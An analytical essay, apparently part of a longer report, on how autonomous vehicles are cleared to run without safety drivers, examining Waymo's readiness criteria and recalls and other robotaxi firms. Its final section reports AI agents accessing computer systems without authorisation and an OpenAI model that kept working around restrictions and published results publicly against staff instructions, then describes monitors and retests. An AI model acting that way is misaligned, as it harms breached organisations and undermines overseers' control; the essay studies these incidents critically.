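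After granting a permit, the DMV can still restrict a fleet's size, operating area, speed and the weather in which it runs, and it can revoke the permit if the risk proves unreasonable. To inform these decisions, manufacturers must report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles, collisions and miles travelled. From July 2026, the police can also issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

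A manufacturer needs a modified permit, with more mileage and more documents, to make certain changes to its service. Inside Global Tech lists seven such changes, from a different level of automation to different days of operation. Any change on the list triggers the requirement, so a company that wants to start running on Sundays may face more paperwork than the added risk justifies.

The rules may not last in this form. The California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, has promised to challenge them in court, and some politicians want to overturn them.

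### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Waymo holds a readiness review for each new release of its driving system. A release is a particular combination of hardware and software for a particular use. Favarò and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, propose twelve criteria for readiness that other companies could also adopt.

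| What the criteria test | Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Design and preparation | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with every cause whose risk exceeds a target |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how risky the remaining ones are |
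| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How well the software avoids crashes that other road users provoke |
| | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and vehicles that staff have to fetch |
| | Rules of the road | How often the software obeys traffic rules, in prepared scenarios and on the street |
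| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | How well the tests cover situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Known problems and live service | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" and staff resolve it on time |
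| | Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new dangers in service and leads to quick action |

Several of the criteria, such as finishing a hazard analysis, measure the quality of the company's work, and the vehicle could drive the same whether or not the company met them. IEC 61508 also relies on criteria of this kind.

To test collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a car running a red light. They compare the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an alert human driver, on whether it crashes and how badly people would be hurt. Reviewers grade the scenarios in groups, and each group has its own minimum score. A group score can hide a problem, because ten slightly gentler crashes with cars might offset one new failure to brake. The result therefore depends on how narrowly the engineers define the groups. Waymo at least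 separates conflicts with vehicles from conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

Reviewers compare the new release's predicted collision rate with that of human drivers, and with those of earlier releases to look for regressions. They also examine particular types of interaction, because an update can lower the overall rate while adding new mistakes.

The review of impeded progress covers unnecessary stops, such as when a shuttle stops for blowing leaves. Reviewers look at delays to other traffic, stops near fast roads, and how much the stops add to the predicted collision rate. They treat a stop from which the vehicle recovers differently from a stranding, where someone has to retrieve it.

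For high-severity risks, one measure is how often the team discovers a new kind of dangerous situation. If engineers still find one every week, there are probably many more they haven't found. A falling rate is reassuring only if they are searching as hard as before and in equally varied places.

Favarò and colleagues also allow the review to use records from earlier approved versions if those remain "behaviorally relevant". That is reasonable for a change to the door locks, but for retrained perception software it assumes much of what the review is supposed to establish, namely that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations that matter. They acknowledge that confidence in the prediction depends on which data went into it.

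### Residual risk as a matter of judgement

All twelve criteria are meant to help decide whether the residual risk of the new release is acceptable. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up the risks of a system with so many different sources of harm and compare the total with a limit. A predicted collision rate and a list of unresolved security weaknesses, for example, have no common unit.

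The reviewers weigh the results together. No criterion formally outranks another, and a release that misses one target won't necessarily fail. But a single event can stop or restrict a deployment, and both have happened at Waymo.

Approving a release also involves deciding how to deploy it. Managers can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, send the release to a few vehicles first, limit the total mileage, or give more of that mileage to the cities they understand best. A mileage limit, like a small initial fleet, reduces the expected number of injuries. If a release would cause a serious injury every 10 million miles on average, the expected number over one million miles is 0.1. A passenger's risk on a given trip is still the same whether the fleet is large or small.

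Three groups at Waymo take part in the decision. Each criterion belongs to a method with a named owner. This technical expert proposes the target and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before each round of reviews and later approves or rejects the release.

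### Can a developer judge its own evidence?

Everyone in that sequence works for Waymo. The safety specialists who write the safety case also work there, although they are independent of the people who designed and ran the methods. Another Waymo reviewer checks the specialists' work for bias.

There are practical reasons to let Waymo decide for itself when to remove the driver. Its engineers have the raw logs and know the simulator's weak points, and an outsider might need months to reach the same understanding. A company that releases software often would find it hard to wait for an external review each time, and might delay a useful fix to avoid one. Waymo also has strong reasons to be careful, because it could lose its permits and its passengers' trust after a serious crash.

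Ottawa's railway illustrates the argument against letting the parties who want a system to open change the pass mark, as they did there. Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets before the results come in, a safeguard Ottawa lacked. But the same board decides what a missed target means, and outsiders can't tell whether it has ever relaxed one, because Favarò and colleagues don't include the targets in their paper. They say the industry and its regulators must first agree on what to measure, and they point to other publications in which Waymo explains how it sets some of its targets.

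Another weakness, at a lower level, is that the same expert proposes a target and later reports on whether the release met it. That person knows the method best, but probably also knows roughly what the next release can achieve.

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers, which let outsiders judge past decisions. But these comparisons appear after the public has been exposed to the risk, and they describe software releases that Waymo may already have replaced. California's requirement for a safety case is a better check on the decision itself, because officials see the argument while they can still refuse permission. How good a check it is will depend on whether they see the targets and the failures as well as the conclusions. Companies could modestly improve this check by filing their targets with the regulator before each review. They could keep the targets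 confidential and would lose no time, and changing the targets unnoticed would be much harder.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

Two standards influence how companies build these arguments. Their requirements differ, and neither specifies how many miles to drive or what crash rate to reach.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that a vehicle does when nothing has broken and the code works as intended, for example because the camera program can't detect a pedestrian against low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Developers sort situations by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. They then try to shrink both hazardous groups by fixing known problems and searching for unknown ones. The developer must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and validation targets for how much evidence is enough to show that the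 criteria are met. Waymo's high-severity assessment, which counts newly discovered situations, follows the same idea.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case. It requires a structured argument that covers the whole product, including maintenance, remote staff and what happens after an update, and it lists many hazards and mistakes that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. It also calls for an assessment by people independent of the design team. A company could meet ISO 21448 in its engineering and still lack the single document UL 4600 requires to tie its evidence together. Even a well-organised safety case depends on how thoroughly the company has searched for unknown hazards.

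California has its own version of a safety case rather than simply adopting UL 4600. Some companies complained that this version requires more than the standard's definition, and the DMV rejected the complaint.

### How Tesla, Nuro and Motional withdrew supervision

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee it called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it gave its first public rides with no monitor in the car, using a few vehicles while the rest of the fleet still had monitors. Press reports described other Tesla cars following some of the vehicles without monitors.

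A chase car, in which staff follow the robotaxi, makes it difficult to say when supervision ended. The staff can reach a stranded robotaxi within a minute, and can perhaps tell a remote colleague to stop it, but they can't press its brake pedal. This is a reasonable step between supervised and unattended operation, provided that nobody counts those miles as evidence of how the robotaxi performs with no staff nearby.

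By November 2026 Tesla had extended its robotaxi service to Dallas with the Cybercab, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla’s Robotaxis* (2026). Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over with the usual controls. The early Austin rides used the Model Y, and Tesla would have to argue that their record applies to the Cybercab. When Tesla announced its first rides without monitors, it did not publish a pass mark or the results that had met it.

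Nuro, which makes the driving software for Lucid electric cars that Uber plans to offer on its app, kept the safety driver for about six months after California allowed it to test without one. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* dates testing with a driver from December 2025 and the permit for driverless tests from May 2026. Uber's employees began riding in the cars in April, with a driver aboard. Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* reports that the permit covers two counties at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night. Driverless tests began in November in four cities south of San Francisco.

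The companies plan to carry employees without a driver first, then the public in early 2027. They had hoped to open to the public before the end of 2026. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) reports that Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, attributed the delay to refining the product and obtaining the last permits. The postponement is some sign that the companies' readiness checks work, although Chapin didn't say which result, if any, had fallen short.

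Nuro says its evidence comes from road tests, large-scale simulation, and trials at a closed course in Las Vegas, where empty cars dealt with crossing pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way. Nuro (2025) explains that owning the course lets its staff control everything from the traffic lights to the layout of the junctions. Just Auto adds that the road trials also test Nuro's end-to-end AI model, a single large learned component. None of these accounts gives a threshold for removing the safety driver.

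Infobae also reports that the 100 or more cars in the driverless phase have better hardware and software than those that ran with a safety driver. The improvements may well make the cars safer, but they also mean that the record from supervised driving comes partly from an earlier version of the vehicle, just when the company most needs that record as evidence that the cars can run without a driver.

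In March 2026, Hyundai-backed Motional began offering rides on Uber's app in Las Vegas with a person at the wheel. It began offering driverless rides there on 2 December. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that the initial fleet has fewer than a dozen cars, which serve the Strip, downtown and some shopping districts but not the airport or the highways.

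Motional says it has driven more than a million autonomous miles in the city, some with safety operators aboard, but it declined to disclose the driverless share, according to CNA. The total is therefore almost useless as evidence about unattended operation. If only 10,000 of those miles were driverless, they would fall far short of what California requires in its driverless phase alone. Motional operates in Nevada, so California's minimums don't apply to it.

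Motional has described its route in general terms. Hyundai's *How Motional’s Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* mentions simulation, repeated tests on closed sites, gradual expansion on public roads, and assessments by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. Waymo's paper doesn't describe an outside assessor. TÜV SÜD had also endorsed Motional's first driverless tests, which Motional (2021) announced after what it called 100,000 hours of staff work on the safety evaluation. But that endorsement came nearly six years earlier and covered an older system, so it is weak evidence about the current one.

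Motional also argues that a driving system made only of one end-to-end learned model might handle 80 to 95 per cent of the problem, which is "not good enough to remove a driver", and that such a model gives engineers too little insight into what it does in rare cases. The percentages are more a figure of speech than a measurement, and Motional sells a competing design. Still, its point about insight fits with why learned components are hard to repair. If engineers can't find out why a model missed a pedestrian, they can't say much about which others it will miss.

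| | Tesla | Nuro, Lucid and Uber | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised running | From June 2025, with passengers | From December 2025; Uber employees rode from April 2026 | Uber passengers rode from March 2026 |
| First step without a person aboard to supervise | Public rides in January 2026, some reportedly with chase cars | Tests without passengers in November 2026 | Public rides in December 2026 |
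| What the company disclosed about readiness | No pass mark or results with the announcement | Types of test | Types of test, and an outside assessor |

None of the three companies told the public what the software had to achieve before they removed the safety driver. They may have had rigorous criteria, but an outsider can compare only the order of the steps and the limits on the service. On that basis, Nuro's programme looks the most cautious, since it tests empty cars first, then carries its partner's employees and only then the public. Nuro also had to satisfy the strictest rules.

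### What replaces the driver

A safety driver brakes in an emergency, sorts out confusing situations, notices when something is wrong with the car, and decides when conditions are too bad to go on. To remove the driver, operators have to assign each of these jobs to someone or something else.

Remote staff can handle confusing situations. Motional's staff never drive the cars but can, for example, tell one to avoid a road. California's rules also provide for remote drivers, who control a vehicle from a distance, and set separate requirements for them. Neither kind of help is much use in an emergency. If a remote worker takes two seconds to see a problem and respond, a shuttle travelling at 25 kilometres an hour has moved 14 metres, and a car at 45 miles an hour has moved 40. The vehicle must therefore avoid the collision by itself, and the remote worker deals with what happens afterwards.

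Remote help can also run short when many vehicles need it at once. Suppose five people look after 100 cars, and each car needs two minutes of help every two hours. On average, fewer than two of the five are busy. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every car asks for help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in the streets, and Waymo said a surge of requests to its remote staff had contributed to the delays. A trial on ordinary days would not reveal this problem. An operator can test for it by making a large part of the fleet ask for help at the same time, just as ship surveyors deliberately have a generator stopped.

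An automatic stop is the main substitute for a safety driver in emergencies and breakdowns. In the Lucid cars, the driving software sends a target rate of slowing, and the vehicle splits the braking between its electric motors and its hydraulic brakes, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Sensors report how much braking force is available, so the software doesn't have to assume that the brakes are working perfectly. Passengers can also ask the car to pull over. Stopping can be unsafe in some places, however, and a car that halts in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine needs somebody to move it quickly. California therefore requires manufacturers to give emergency crews a way to override the system manually.

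Staff who monitor a whole fleet can recognise the first failure as a systematic fault and suspend the service before it happens again. A safety driver who catches a mistake protects only one car, while the others keep the same fault. Waymo's field safety team can suspend all or part of the company's service. Monitoring comes too late for the people in the first incident, and it depends on the vehicle reporting that something went wrong. The vehicle may not report a near miss if it never detected the person it nearly hit.

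Limiting the operating domain reduces how often the other safeguards are needed. Motional avoids highways for now, and Waymo has restricted its freeway driving. The software can use a map to enforce limits on place, but limits on weather are harder to enforce because fog can form mid-trip. The software must then recognise that it has left the conditions it was approved for, using sensors already impaired by the fog, and find somewhere safe to stop. A safety driver would have done this unprompted, so the operator should test the software's ability to do it separately, before removing the driver.

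## Did Waymo's software repairs hold?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed three recalls for faults in vehicles that were already running without safety drivers. The vehicles had passed stopped school buses, driven on into flood water and entered closed freeway construction zones. Neither the school-bus repair nor the construction-zone repair stopped the incidents. It is harder to tell how much the repairs helped, because the number of incidents also depends on how far the fleet drives and how closely people watch it.

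A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and describe the remedy. This counts as a recall even if the company only sends new software to cars it owns. The accounts in these notices are Waymo's own version of events.

### A regression near school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's vehicles stopped, or began to, and then moved off too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had features to keep the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes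 calculated that the waiting Waymo vehicle was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road.

This was a regression, since the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Changing one part of a system can make another part misbehave, and here the existing features for getting out of the way now acted on different predictions. Engineers who tested the two parts separately might have found nothing wrong with either, and the August version presumably passed Waymo's readiness review.

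The first known case was on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it included other changes to how the vehicles behaved around buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

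NHTSA had already opened an investigation on 17 October because of a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a vehicle that came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus, close to the students getting off.

Waymo says it installed the fix after "successful validation", but doesn't describe the tests or what counted as passing. It also never took the vehicles out of service, so nobody had to decide whether they were ready to return. Waymo could perhaps have gone back to the software it used before August, though it would have lost whatever the newer release had improved. The notice doesn't mention this option.

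### More passes after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could check the repair for itself. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. By 20 November the district's lawyer had counted five more violations. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some vehicles may not have had it yet.

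The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient to boost safety, and Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025) reports that the company believed they had meaningfully improved performance. Both are claims of improvement, and vehicles that have improved a great deal can still pass some stopped school buses.

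In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Such a small test could easily miss the problem. If the cars met a bus 100 times and the software failed once in 1,000 encounters, the test would have a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures. An empty parking lot may also lack the traffic that led the software to classify the car as blocking somebody.

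The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to the agency's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and there was no crash.

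The recall repair may have worked as intended that morning, since the vehicle had stopped and does not seem to have moved again in order to clear the road. A person made the last error, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a vehicle past a stop arm, and better predictions would not fix that. Waymo could have required a second person to confirm the answer, or had the vehicle wait whenever its cameras detected anything like a stop arm. Either rule would have caused some delay behind buses that were merely parked.

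There may have been other faults too. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that some Waymo vehicles didn't stop for the bus at all. The recall concerns vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again. A repair could completely fix that fault and still leave vehicles passing the bus for other reasons.

### What the regulator found a year later

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also examine what caused the later incidents, and it hasn't concluded that the repair failed. Waymo said it had made significant improvements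 and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The published counts differ, partly because they measure different things. The lowest count for Austin appears in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the query document.

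| Source | Kind of event | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall notice | Citations linked to the August fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin district, in School Transportation News | All Waymo violations | School year to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Austin district, in Claims Journal | Distinct violations | Not given | 19 |
| Atlanta schools, in Claims Journal | Violations | Not given | 6 |
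| NHTSA's query, in Bot Mutiny | Citations from the Austin district | Not given | 8 |

The figure of 19 is probably older, since the district already had 24 in January. NHTSA's total would be the most useful, but Bot Mutiny reports that the regulator has marked it confidential.

### How many incidents should a working repair leave?

The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened 50 weeks after that, of which about 36 were school weeks. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after it, the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7 per school week, a drop of more than 60 per cent.

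The fleet also grew. NHTSA estimated it at 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, while the construction-zone recall the following June covered 3,871. After months of news coverage, more people were watching for Waymo vehicles near school buses. Both changes would raise the count even if each vehicle behaved better.

If accurate, Waymo's claim of no citations since March is strong evidence that its citation rate fell. The earlier twelve citations came in just over seven weeks, or about 1.6 a week. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November, so at the old rate Waymo would have expected about 33 more. With none in 20 weeks, the zero-failure bound puts the rate below 0.15 a week with 95 per cent confidence, less than a tenth of the old rate. That would mean either that the vehicles behave much better around buses or that the authorities have become much less likely to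 issue a ticket.

However, the claim doesn't show that the November repair worked. Waymo picked the starting date after it knew the results, although luck can't explain much of a clean period in which 33 citations were expected. The bigger problem is that vehicles kept passing buses for at least two months after the update. Waymo has had time since then to change its software and its instructions to remote staff, so later changes may explain the clean period instead.

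Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. The Austin cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 are well under 1 per cent of the total for the same months. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall. But these totals can't show whether Waymo vehicles do better than human drivers unless we know how often they meet a stopped bus, because they may also make up less than 1 per cent of Austin's traffic. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for this number for each vehicle, the software version in each incident, and the measures Waymo used in its tests. With those answers, an analyst could calculate the failure rate of each version.

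### Into freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Problems began in Phoenix the following spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better ways to identify closures.

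On 18 May seven vehicles in the Bay Area entered lanes under construction by a different route, driving between the cones from the next lane. Waymo wrote that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The April measures may have worked well against closed ramps but done nothing to stop vehicles from driving between cones.

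Seven vehicles in a day is what one would expect from a systematic fault, so the seven are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven independent ones. They also suggest that Waymo's monitoring didn't stop the fleet after the first vehicle went in, although the notice gives no times and the vehicles may have followed one another closely.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 systems and software going back to March 2022. Unlike the school-bus fault, this one therefore wasn't introduced by a recent update, and Waymo had no earlier version without the fault to return to.

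The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible backup because it limits the harm if the vehicle enters a zone, but it also depends on the software recognising the zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and let remote staff do more to help a vehicle that enters one.

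### Nine days from update to freeway

Waymo returned to freeways quickly. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter acknowledging Waymo's 12 June report, describes the remedy as still under development. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and finished installing it on 29 June. Waymo doesn't describe the tests that came before the return. In May it had said that the restrictions would last until it had identified and appropriately addressed the root causes. Engineers can meet that condition without showing how often vehicles still enter closed lanes.

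Ordinary driving in those nine days could not have shown it either. The incursions listed in the notice fell on three days in about six months of public freeway service, or one day in 60. Even with the whole fleet running the old software, Waymo would have had an 86 per cent chance of going nine days without an incursion. It would have needed simulation, or test drivers who sought out closures, and it may have used both.

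The fleet then drove on freeways for 133 days without an incursion that the authorities have made public. At the old rate, the chance of this was only 11 per cent. But on 5 November three vehicles entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. One day with a known incursion in 133, compared with three in 180 before, is consistent with either a real improvement or no change.

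The next day a Waymo vehicle tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police hold back the cars behind them to clear the road ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the vehicle to slow it down. This incident is weaker evidence about whether the June repair held, because that repair improved the response to emergency vehicles only where the software detected a possible construction zone. It may reflect a separate weakness that nobody had tried to fix.

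The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has not published a figure for how reliably they must do so.

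Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and has not said how long the suspension will last. Waymo has thus returned from unattended to supervised operation, but only on freeways. The hold point has also moved, because Waymo announced its own return in June but needs the DMV's agreement for the next one in California.

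### Closing the flooded roads first

Waymo handled floods in the opposite order. On 20 April 2026 an empty vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The recall covered 3,791 systems, and Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the notice. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

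Narrowing the domain took hours, whereas the school-bus update took 18 days from decision to last vehicle. Narrowing the domain also carried no risk of a regression in the driving software, but it worked only as well as the forecasts and maps behind it. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets. Those may have been slower streets outside the recall, but either way the fleet could still reach flooded streets despite the restriction.

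Austin asked for the same kind of measure. Keeping vehicles off the road for eight hours on school days would have cost Waymo a lot of business, but a smaller restriction, such as avoiding the bus routes during those hours, might have removed most of the risk.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's best argument against suspending its service is that human drivers are more dangerous. It claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If these figures are right, passengers who take an ordinary taxi during a suspension are probably less safe.

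That is a good reason not to shut down the whole fleet over school buses, but a much weaker reason to keep driving where a fault occurs. A vehicle can be far safer than a human driver on most streets and still be dangerous to a road crew. The figures might not reveal that danger because they are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and public freeway rides began only in November 2025.

The lack of collisions near school buses doesn't prove much either. Twelve passes without a collision would rule out only a collision risk above about 22 per cent per pass, with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo probably knows of more than 12 passes, but it would need hundreds without a collision to show that the risk is low, and nobody should let cars pass school buses to collect that evidence.

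In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), outside experts supported the freeway restriction without rejecting the technology. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data still show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often can't understand context. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University welcomed "more of a firm hand than we've seen before."

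### Was learned software to blame?

The public record doesn't show whether the faults were in learned components or hand-written rules. All three recall notices leave the field for the cause blank. The school-bus notice describes a new prediction method and a wrong priority, but doesn't specify whether either was learned from data or written as rules. Developers often use learned components for prediction, so a learned fault is plausible. "Failing to recognise the construction zone" also sounds like a fault in a learned component, while the weight given to other hazards could be a number that an engineer set by hand.

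Whether Waymo retrained a model or corrected a rule matters because a retrained model usually needs more retesting. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain how the failure occurred and describe each change, so the regulator may know more than the public does.

### When is a repair complete?

Waymo used "complete" to mean that every vehicle had the new software. The completion date is easy to establish and matters to a regulator, since an unrepaired vehicle is still dangerous, but it is not evidence that the software works. On 17 November 2025, Waymo had finished the installation but had at most 12 days of experience with the new version on public roads.

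Waymo could have had better evidence soon afterwards. Suppose the faulty software passed one stopped bus in 500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the repair had cut this to less than one in 5,000, Waymo would need 15,000 encounters in which no vehicle passed the bus. If 3,000 vehicles each met a stopped bus every other school day, the fleet would reach that number in ten school days. A large fleet can therefore test a repair for a failure this frequent in weeks. But the vehicles would be meeting buses before Waymo knew whether the repair worked, so a safety driver should be aboard for the first of those encounters.

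Waymo installed the update over 12 days, so it could also have compared vehicles running the new software with vehicles still running the old, possibly in the same cities and near the same buses. Any difference in how often the two groups passed a bus could not have come from the season or from extra publicity. Waymo may have made this comparison, but it didn't report one in the recall notice.

Construction zones are harder to test because closures are rarer and repeated trips past the same one add little evidence. Test drivers would need to visit many different closures, including some at night and some with missing cones. Waymo would also need to decide beforehand how many times the cars could enter a closure before the software needed more work.

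EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that keeps changing. The company has a point, since a recall notice describes one remedy for one version, and the fleet may be running another version within weeks. But frequent updates are also a reason to ask for more evidence after a repair, because the school-bus fault arrived in an update and a later one could bring it back.

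## How are AI agents cleared for long unattended work?

Unlike Waymo's vehicles, which do one job on mapped streets, a general-purpose AI agent carries out whatever task a user gives it. It is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, run programs and use websites. Some agents now work on a task for hours or days, and few users will read every step, so in practice the agents run unattended even when the user is nearby.

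In 2026 several AI agents accessed real computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed four incidents from its own testing. Both companies paused some of their work and later resumed it, so each had to decide when it was ready to restart.

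### Withdrawing a model and bringing it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model from internal use and later brought it back. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and gave staff limited, monitored access. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published results on a public website after staff had told it to share them only inside the company. In another, each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, whose failures had not shown up in the company's existing tests.

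To fix these problems, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been getting worse at this in long sessions. The company also added an automatic monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

| What OpenAI did | Closest stage in commissioning | What it published about passing the stage |
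|---|---|---|
| Tested the model before internal use | Testing | No pass mark |
| Gave staff limited, monitored access | Supervised running, in a loose sense | No criterion for expanding access |
| Paused access after incidents | Withdrawal from service | The reasons, but no threshold |
| Retrained the model and added a monitor | Repair | A description of each measure |
| Replayed situations that had gone wrong | Retesting | The new safeguards caught "considerably more", and the misses were of low severity |
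| Restored limited access | Return to service | No serious circumvention in several weeks |

Monitored agent work only loosely resembles supervised running, because a safety driver watches the road all the time, whereas nobody can watch an agent for three days. Instead, a monitor watches the agent, and the user steps in when the monitor raises an alert.

"Considerably more" could mean a rise from 20 to 60 per cent or from 50 to 95, and OpenAI says only that it replayed a small set of cases. OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the replay is weak evidence about new ones. The model's behaviour also varies from run to run, so some replays may not have tested the monitor because the model behaved well. If the model misbehaves in 30 per cent of replays of a situation, it has a 17 per cent chance of behaving well five times in a row.

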